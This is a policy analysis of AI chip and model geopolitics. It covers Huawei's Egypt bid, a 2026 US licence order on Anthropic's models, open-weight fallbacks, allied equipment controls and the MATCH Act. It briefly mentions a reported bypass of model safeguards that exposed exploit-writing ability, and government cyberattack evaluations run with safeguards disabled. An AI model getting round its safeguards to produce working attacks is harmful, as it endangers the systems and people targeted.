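Huawei tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips to data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia without success, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. In August 2026, a tender document in Cairo showed that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that the bid included 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. If completed, the deal would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced chips.

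By Epoch AI's rating, the whole order is equivalent to at most about 1,000 H100s, or 400 of Nvidia's current chips. Stan (2026) nevertheless reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that the State Department was assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. So Egypt may have gained from Huawei's offer before buying any chips. Egypt also already has an American option, a planned "sovereign" AI data centre that will run on Nvidia processors, which Tanner describes in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*.

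Other possible deployments are at an earlier stage. In June, Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September, Malaysia was weighing the chips for a state AI project despite a US warning about them (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). That warning is itself a drawback, because a government that buys Ascend chips as protection against US pressure may attract more of it.

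On 30 November 2026 Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China, two months after the domestic launch. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) named no customers. Renting out computing power may suit Huawei better than selling scarce chips, since the company keeps the hardware and can move capacity between clients. But renting protects the client less than buying would, because the client is left with no chips if Huawei or Beijing ends the service.

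### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The clearest example of a hosted service disappearing comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that a specific export needs a licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the reported trigger was the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

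Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Companies that used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier, whatever platform it sold through. Some of these companies were in the middle of a task. Government users in allied countries also lost access, and their contracts generally gave them no remedy.

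A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Washington lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that Anthropic still planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

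The order also extended US export controls to foreign customers' remote use of American software, which had not generally counted as an export. Until then, the controls had in practice covered shipments of chips and transfers of model weights. The department published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies. In the hedging model above, the order is close to the worst possible signal about cut-off risk, because it did not depend on any buyer's behavior.

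French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The European Union stressed digital sovereignty but also signed the Pax Silica declaration later that month. On 1 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to step up its talks with Anthropic to get access to Mythos and had an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, but Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

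Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked that trusted partners help design export controls so that both sides would apply similar standards. Neither the EU nor the UAE responded by pulling away from Washington. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company with an interest in the matter, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and work with US technology where possible, adding, "We'll build around what we can't."

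### Open-weight models

An order like the one in June has little effect on a model that a government has already downloaded, because the company that released it cannot recall the file. Installed chips also keep working after a cut-off, but a data centre needs new deliveries to grow, whereas a government can copy a model file onto every machine it has available. A cut-off does block access to newer versions, so the downloaded model becomes outdated.

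Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen and the models of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a joint study in which the British and US governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

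The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models. The tests also covered only cyberattacks. The paper describes Kimi K3 as a capable general-purpose system and says that much routine defensive work, such as sorting alerts or reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. Kimi K3 would therefore probably be an adequate fallback for most tasks at a ministry or a bank. It would fall furthest short in defending against attackers who have a better model.

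The model still needs hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 need 1.4 terabytes of memory. One copy would fill ten Ascend 950DTs or eighteen 80-gigabyte H100s, before allowing any room for users' requests, which is a small number of chips for a data centre. The 600 chips that Huawei offered Egypt for running models could hold several dozen copies if all were 950DTs. Huawei's limited output matters much less to a state that only wants to run a good model than to one that wants to train its own.

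The cost is moderate too. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than ten million. On current trends, training a large frontier model from scratch will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Most states with national AI programmes have therefore taken an open-weight model and trained it further on local data, as some Gulf developers have done with Chinese models.

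Several former US officials expect the June order to increase demand for Chinese models. Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary on technology, thought much of the world would now prefer them "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, formerly of the Commerce Department, said China could offer the models, and often the infrastructure they run on, free or much more cheaply. Both made these forecasts within weeks of the order, in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Weinstein compared the pattern to Huawei's earlier expansion abroad and warned that countries could end up with Chinese systems that do not work with American ones. This risk comes mainly from the infrastructure, because a government that downloads only the model can run it on Nvidia chips and replace it when something better appears.

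Washington could restrict this fallback as well. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, asking it to keep foreign open models available to US developers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. A US ban could not erase copies already abroad, but it might make them awkward to use for any company with American customers or cloud contracts. *Sovereign by necessity* advises governments to keep lawfully obtained copies themselves, along with the capacity to run them. Future versions are also exposed to US policy because Chinese labs still train on American chips.

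### China's draft export controls

Beijing can restrict Chinese technology too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models outside China, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese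 AI* (2026).

The draft changes nothing for a state that already has a copy of Kimi K3. Access to later models is uncertain, because a ministry can still refuse a simplified licence. The draft restricts hosted access least, but that is also the supply Beijing could cut off fastest if it changed its mind. If the entries on computing clusters turn out to cover what Huawei sells abroad, an Egyptian data centre could need approval from Beijing and still annoy Washington.

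Some analysts had already warned that states using Chinese open-weight models as insurance against US pressure would be exposed if Beijing's interests shifted, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

### Who runs the data centres, and on whose chips

A government may hope to avoid both vetoes by building at home. To find out how much control this gives, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They asked an AI search tool the same question about sovereign computing projects in each of 193 countries, searched manually where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. The data cover $360 billion of investment and end in the third quarter of 2024.

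Richardson and colleagues were most interested in the operator, the company that runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it. Public, private and mixed ownership were about equally common, but an operator is subject to the law of its home country wherever its machines are. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. The table shows each operator group's share of projects and of investment. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a rough measure of computing power.

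| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operate projects that account for nearly half of AI investment, and about three-quarters of the investment whose operator is known. Counting every role, including hardware supply and finance, US companies take part in 93% of AI investment and Chinese companies in 0.3%. Every AI project whose processors Richardson and colleagues could identify used at least some US-designed ones.

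The chip finding is the more robust of the two, although few projects disclosed their chips. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, and local companies may well run much of it. The search question was about partnerships with large companies, which probably brought up more American names. The paper's figure of 53% for the share of investment operated by foreign companies seems to include Chinese companies operating in China, and without them the share is about 49%. The near absence of Chinese operators is partly due to how little China publishes, and the data predate Huawei's attempts to sell the Ascend 950 abroad.

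The study suggests that the US government could exert pressure through data centre operators as well as chip exports. A data centre with a US operator could lose service even if its chips were already installed, because Washington could give the operator an order much like the one it gave Anthropic. Richardson and colleagues combine their figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If US companies operate 48% of the rest, Washington has some legal claim over about 76% of the total. That claim doesn't guarantee control, since the host country also has jurisdiction and the operator might resist. But a government that wants a data centre as insurance has good reason to choose a domestic operator.

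### National programmes in Europe and elsewhere

Governments now spend heavily on "sovereign AI". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks these projects in an index that *Sovereign by necessity* cites. About 70% involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The think tank concludes that a country that builds national data centres to escape US cloud companies mostly moves its dependence to another layer of US technology.

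The European Union's programme is the largest outside the Gulf by announced investment. Its InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. European-led consortia would run them, which deals with the operator problem, but the processors would be imported. With current Nvidia chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, four gigafactories would have the computing power of a million H100s. Huawei's entire 2026 output of Ascend chips would provide less than that, so Europe could not use them as a full substitute. Electricity is another handicap, since industrial users in Europe pay roughly double the US price.

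Other countries have chosen narrower aims. India supports Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education, but the country still needs foreign capital and chips. Japan pays for selected domestic models and computing capacity as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. Kenya offers geothermal power to attract a data-centre campus, for which foreign partners supply the hardware and platforms.

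Most of these programmes are not reactions to the June order. India's 2020 data-centre policy already presented domestic hosting as a way to protect national interests, and the European Commission was calling domestic data centres essential to sovereignty by April 2025. Europe's plan could be a response to earlier scares, such as the January 2025 tiers, but industrial policy would explain it about as well.

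### The argument over digital sovereignty

Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity" in June 2026, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force. The timing was unfortunate, but the argument is serious. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs three to five billion dollars and soon needs replacing. The fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. A smaller country that tries to compete will probably spend a great deal on a model that its own companies would rather not use. The Tony Blair Institute argues that states will fall behind mainly by failing to deploy the AI that is already available. US companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a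 strong reason to keep supplying foreign customers.

Defenders of sovereignty can answer the last point with the June order, since Anthropic's commercial interest did not keep its models available. They can also cite satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Although Europe was a close ally, it built its own system, Galileo. *Sovereign by necessity* takes this as evidence that a supplier state's assurances are never fully credible, even between allies.

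The comparison with Galileo makes the case for sovereignty look slightly stronger than it is. Galileo could match GPS and then stay useful for years, whereas a European frontier model would need a much larger budget every year to stay at the frontier. Reaching a fixed level of performance is easier, because better methods halve the computing power required about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build something like last year's model, but it could usually download a similar one for free.

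Helberg's criticism is strong against attempts to train a national rival to the best US models, but much weaker against a state that wants to keep operating through another cut-off like June's. That state needs a good open-weight model stored on its own disks, engineers who can run it, and a modest, domestically operated data centre. The chips can be American if they arrive before the cut-off.

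## Why chipmaking allies restrict sales to China only in part

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply the chip industry, so Washington mostly wants them to give up Chinese customers. All five restrict some exports to China, but their companies still earn billions there each year. Their controls are weaker than US controls partly because most of these governments lack legal powers that the US Bureau of Industry and Security relies on, and partly because they have chosen to restrict less than they could.

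### What each ally restricts

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In June 2023 it introduced a licence requirement for the newer deep ultraviolet immersion machines as well. These use an older generation of lithography, but a factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times. In September 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older immersion models. ASML already needed US licences to sell these to some Chinese factories, so the main effect was to move the decision from Washington to The Hague. The Dutch government apparently cares about who makes the licensing decision, as well as how much ASML can sell.

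Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Germany's main role is supplying parts for ASML's machines, including optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. Dutch controls on the finished machines also limit where those parts end up.

Taiwan restricts its citizens and companies from helping China's chip industry. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies may supply only with a licence. South Korea has used a law against industrial technology leaks to stop companies from moving know-how to China, mainly to protect Korean firms from competitors. South Korea did not receive the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands got from the December 2024 US equipment rule, so US licensing applies to Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when they ship from South Korea.

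### What their laws allow

In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston compare these governments' powers and distinguish four kinds of export control. List-based controls cover specified goods, software or technology. End-user controls cover named buyers. End-use controls cover normally unrestricted goods if the buyer will use them for a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips. Services controls cover activities like repairing a machine, even if no restricted item changes hands.

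| Control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with rules specific to China | All can list such items on their own; the Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023 |
| End users | The Entity List, which includes Huawei and SMIC | EU states have no such power and must use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| End uses | Items for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
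| Services | US citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only, though South Korea and Taiwan restrict some help through other laws |

The allies' export control systems are narrow because they grew out of agreements to stop the spread of weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, adds items only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new item. The process can take three years. The arrangement also rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

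Like allied rules, US rules on services used to cover only support for weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS declared that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" such support, which brought the work of American engineers under the existing rule. Allied governments do not interpret their own rules this way. Their apparent lack of power to restrict this work may therefore be partly a matter of interpretation, although a Dutch or Japanese court might not accept the American reading.

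A control that covers only listed goods is easy to get around. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same from a factory abroad.

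Governments can choose which machines to list and which licences to refuse. BIS generally presumes that it will deny licences to sell controlled chips to China, which makes the licence requirement close to a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption. Dutch and Japanese licensing officers can also refuse a licence for a listed machine because of who is buying it, so the lack of an Entity List matters mainly for unlisted equipment. Allen and Goldston conclude that missing powers alone cannot explain the gaps, but leave open whether weak allied will or poor American diplomacy is more to blame. Parliaments can also create powers that governments lack. China, for example, has passed at least five laws since 2020 to strengthen its economic weapons.

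The Dutch and Japanese governments also chose when their 2023 controls would start. They announced their plans in March, but Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

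### How much the toolmakers sell to China

ASML's Chinese business is still large, though its share of total sales has fallen. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported that China will provide roughly 20% of the company's revenue in 2026. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), so the Chinese share is worth about €9 billion. In 2025 China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales, or around €8 billion before servicing. The share has therefore fallen mostly because customers elsewhere are buying much more.

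Other toolmakers depended more on China in the financial years that ended in 2025. It provided about 40% of revenue at Tokyo Electron, about 30% at Applied Materials, and about a third at Lam Research and KLA, though the current boom has probably reduced these shares too. Despite stricter rules, the American companies were still selling a great deal to Chinese factories that make less advanced chips. The US House committee on China calculated that these four toolmakers and ASML sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022.

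Differences between two countries' export rules can shift an order from one country to the other only if companies in both make the machine. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so a ban on US sales does not send it new customers for those machines. Its nearest competitor in immersion lithography is Japan's Nikon, so a Dutch restriction works better if Japan has one too. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and in deposition, which adds thin layers of material to a chip. If an American company cannot supply a Chinese factory on the Entity List, Tokyo Electron can often still bid for the order, provided the tool is not on Japan's list. Applied Materials told investors in late 2025 that US restrictions kept it out of a growing part of the Chinese market that foreign competitors could still serve.

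Kevin Wolf, a former US official for export administration, predicted this in Senate testimony in February 2023. He said the arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan did not restrict their citizens' activities, sales to named Chinese buyers, or the making of chipmaking equipment in China. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep selling goods and services that American ones could not. It is hard to measure how much business has moved as a result, because Chinese toolmakers have also taken orders away from US companies and stockpiling has raised everyone's sales.

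### Servicing machines already in China

The rules differ most on servicing. KLA and Lam stopped supporting installed machines at YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, within days of the October 2022 US rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers still cannot service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. The Dutch and Japanese governments allow servicing even for models whose sale they would now refuse.

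A chip factory needs this help constantly, so toolmakers keep full-time staff on site to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. For example, the laser that produces a DUV machine's light eventually wears out, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without outside service all of these tools could be inoperable within a year.

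ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese factories would stop so quickly. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China locally, and many could move to a Chinese employer. Chinese companies also make some replacement parts, including light sources from a Beijing firm called RSLaser. Etching and deposition tools would be the easiest to maintain or replace, because Chinese toolmakers are already close to the necessary standard. Lithography would be much harder, because China has no comparable machine of its own. YMTC is still operating four years after it lost American support, but it still had access to Dutch and Japanese engineers, so its survival is weak evidence of what a joint ban would do.

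Allied governments have more legal power over servicing than the table above suggests. They cannot use a services control to forbid an ASML employee in Shanghai from adjusting a machine, but they can add spare parts and software updates to their export control lists, because companies export these like any other product. A government could therefore start making servicing much harder with the powers it already has. It could not stop local engineers from using what they know, but an American rule on ASML could not do so either once those engineers had left for a Chinese company.

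Servicing tools in China is worth nearly 6% of ASML's revenue, if China's share of servicing is the same as its share of total sales. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue, and the company's worldwide service and upgrade sales were €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of revenue. ChinaTalk writes that companies get as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China, but for ASML that is more than all its Chinese business brings in. The 25% figure may come from ASML's worldwide service sales. ASML would probably also lose some machine sales under a servicing ban, since few factories would buy equipment that its maker could not repair.

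### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

South Korea's largest exposure to China is the factories its chipmakers own there. Samsung makes flash memory, the kind used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants hold a large part of each company's worldwide memory capacity. The October 2022 rules would have required a licence for every shipment of American tools to the plants, so BIS gave both companies a one-year authorisation. In October 2023 it replaced this with "validated end-user" status, which let approved plants receive listed equipment indefinitely without individual licences.

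On 29 August 2025 BIS announced it would end this status on 31 December. It said it intended to grant licences to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. At the end of December, Washington approved the equipment the two companies could bring into their Chinese plants during 2026. TSMC, which had lost the same status for a factory in Nanjing, received an annual licence too.

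Annual approval probably made little immediate difference to production, but it gave Washington much more leverage over the companies. Washington can now reconsider every year without revoking anything, and the companies have to predict which parts they will need. Memory factories also need regular upgrades to stay competitive, so a plant allowed only to maintain its current technology slowly loses value even if it stays open.

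According to the theory of swing states, South Korea should have been able to resist US pressure because US chip companies need its memory. Its importance kept Korean factories in China open but did not preserve their indefinite authorisation, and losing that gives Korean companies a reason to put new capacity elsewhere. Doing so would reduce Korean dependence on both powers, but mainly by giving up part of the Chinese business, which is the opposite of how hedging usually works. Washington also has its own reasons to leave the plants alone, since closing them would raise memory prices for American buyers and send customers to Chinese memory makers such as YMTC.

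### Chinese retaliation

Allies also have to consider how Beijing might retaliate if they tighten restrictions. As the Dutch government moved closer to the US controls, Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, warned that "China won't just swallow this". On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rule, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Beijing did not call it retaliation, but the timing suggested a connection.

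Rare earths give China more leverage, because the magnets in most electric motors contain them. In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. Some European car suppliers had to stop production lines within weeks, although Europe had not imposed the tariffs. In October, China announced a much broader rule, which covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials would review exports for use in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case. The rule resembled the US foreign direct product rule and could have covered machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Beijing suspended it for a year after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, but kept the April licensing requirement.

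China can also target a single ally. In January 2026, it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and related buyers. The ban was a response to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan, not to chip controls, but Japanese officials are likely to consider it when deciding on new equipment rules.

The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly the harm from restrictions can spread to other industries. Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Dutch court documents show that US officials warned in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to be exempt from US restrictions. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a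 listed company, including Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe, and denied acting under American pressure.

An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive on 1 October. Three days later China's commerce ministry banned exports from the company's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers warned that they might run out of parts. After the Trump–Xi meeting, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year and Beijing began allowing exports for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were still fighting over control of the business.

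The Dutch government had its own reasons for acting, so China was not simply punishing it for following Washington. Still, Washington and Beijing eased the dispute as part of a larger bargain that served their own interests, and The Hague could not count on having a say. Chinese retaliation of this kind offsets American pressure. In the hedging model above, s was the penalty a state expects from the United States for keeping its Chinese ties. A state that also expects China to punish it for dropping those ties should subtract that penalty from s, and will keep more of them.

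### What the MATCH Act would require

Some members of Congress have concluded that allies will not close these gaps voluntarily. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and ChinaTalk considers the Senate's companion bill the same in substance.

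The House bill as introduced tells US officials to seek two bans from every ally that makes the relevant equipment. The first would cover selling or servicing covered equipment anywhere in China. Covered equipment includes every DUV immersion machine, however old or imprecise, and potentially any other tool that China cannot yet make in large numbers at a comparable standard. The second would cover supplying or servicing almost anything at certain Chinese facilities, including advanced chip factories and any plant that has ever belonged to SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT, Huawei, the manufacturer Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker.

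US officials would have 150 days to certify that allies had adopted these controls or others with the same practical effect. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. For any ally that had not complied, they would have to impose the restrictions themselves through US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. Under the bill, that jurisdiction would cover a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or even with a chip presumably made using American technology. CSIS read similar wording in the December 2024 rule as covering effectively every chip on earth, so ASML could not avoid the restrictions just by replacing its American parts.

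The countrywide ban exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate. This should protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants from the new bans, but BIS could still refuse their next annual approval. The House text would outlast the current administration but expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates the bill's effect when it describes it as making controls nearly permanent.

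### The arguments for and against it

Supporters of a countrywide ban say the present rules punish American companies without keeping the technology from China. Senator Pete Ricketts, in a statement published by Senate Democrats, said that US equipment controls were stricter than those of close allies and that Beijing used front companies to get around controls on named buyers. A countrywide ban would make front companies much less useful because sellers would no longer need to identify the real customer. The fairness argument is strongest for Tokyo Electron's products and weaker for lithography, where ASML has no American competitor.

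The servicing ban is probably the most powerful part of the bill because it could reduce what Chinese factories produce with machines they already own, while sales bans leave those machines running. Supporters can also point out that the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and that the 2023 agreement did not restrict servicing.

The bill's success would depend partly on how much equipment China stockpiles during the grace period. With the extension, that period could last 240 days, or about eight months, compared with the delay of four to six months in 2023, when Chinese equipment imports rose sharply. Under the bill, US officials would have to report on steps to prevent stockpiling before granting the extension, but they would have little control over legal Dutch and Japanese sales before the new rules applied.

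The deadline may also be too short for allies to comply. Japan needed four months and the Netherlands six to put list-based controls into effect under existing laws. A services control might require new legislation, and no Dutch coalition could be confident of passing that in five months. Washington would then probably impose its own rules on at least some allied companies, whatever their governments intended.

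An ally would also gain little by complying. ASML loses the sales even if The Hague refuses to ban them, because Washington then bans them itself. Complying lets the Dutch government run its own licensing system, which it values, but does not help ASML's revenue. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version emphasizes positive incentives more. Allies may also ask why they should stop selling older machines to China when Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip there.

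Opponents also worry that a ban would make China's own toolmakers advance faster. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not consider Chinese lithography companies a competitive threat, saying that they have made little progress and lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). If he is right, a ban would hurt China more, which supports the case for one, but it would also give these companies the motivation they lack. Based on the evidence on individual tools, I think this risk is larger for etching and deposition, where Chinese alternatives exist, than for lithography.

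European governments have objected mainly to the method. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of Politico's reporting. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and that Europe's existing ones had "no leakage". His claim may be true of the goods Europe lists, but it does not address the complaint about servicing, which European rules mostly permit. Zeiss, which would lose orders along with ASML, warned of disruption to global supply chains.

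Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, most of the company's Chinese business. JPMorgan expected a 10% cut in ASML's 2028 revenue, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). That would be about half of China's current share of ASML's revenue, and seems more plausible if ASML can keep selling its simplest machines there.

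Commercial protection explains the Dutch position better than hedging does. The government defends almost exactly the sales of one large exporter, and ministers have not argued that the country needs China as insurance against the United States. They do want to keep control over Dutch exports, as their 2024 decision to take over licensing from Washington showed. If the United States overrides that control, the Netherlands may start seeking protection from American pressure, which has not been its main concern so far.

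### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Supporters attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The same article reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

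The delay did not happen. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that on 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that included a version of the act, and that the House could vote on it that week. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told them that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies may currently sell to China. It also presses allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese factories, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December neither chamber had held its final vote.

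## How Gulf states gained access to US chips, and on what terms

The Netherlands and South Korea can bargain with Washington because the chip industry needs what they make. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar make no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, so they bargain as customers. They can offer money, electricity and military cooperation, and they can promise to deny China access to the hardware. Some Emirati buyers can now import US chips without a licence, which no Saudi or Qatari buyer can do. In return, the UAE has accepted far more American supervision than the other two countries.

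### How G42 gave up Huawei

G42 is the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Huawei helped build G42's infrastructure, and US officials worried that China might use Emirati data centres to develop weapons, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats that criticises the Trump family's dealings with the UAE.

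Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. Before the deal, G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The US government had made removing Chinese hardware a condition of the investment, according to CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*. The Biden administration also required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to the think tank CEPA. Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and said a binding agreement with the US and Emirati governments backed the deal.

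G42 is a fairly clear case of a company giving up a Chinese tie because Washington singled out that tie and offered a reward for ending it. G42 lost a supplier that could have helped it through a US cut-off, and it came to rely on a cloud controlled by an American company. But it did not get secure access to chips. Nine months later, the AI Diffusion Framework put the UAE in its middle tier, where chip imports were capped.

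### The May 2025 agreements

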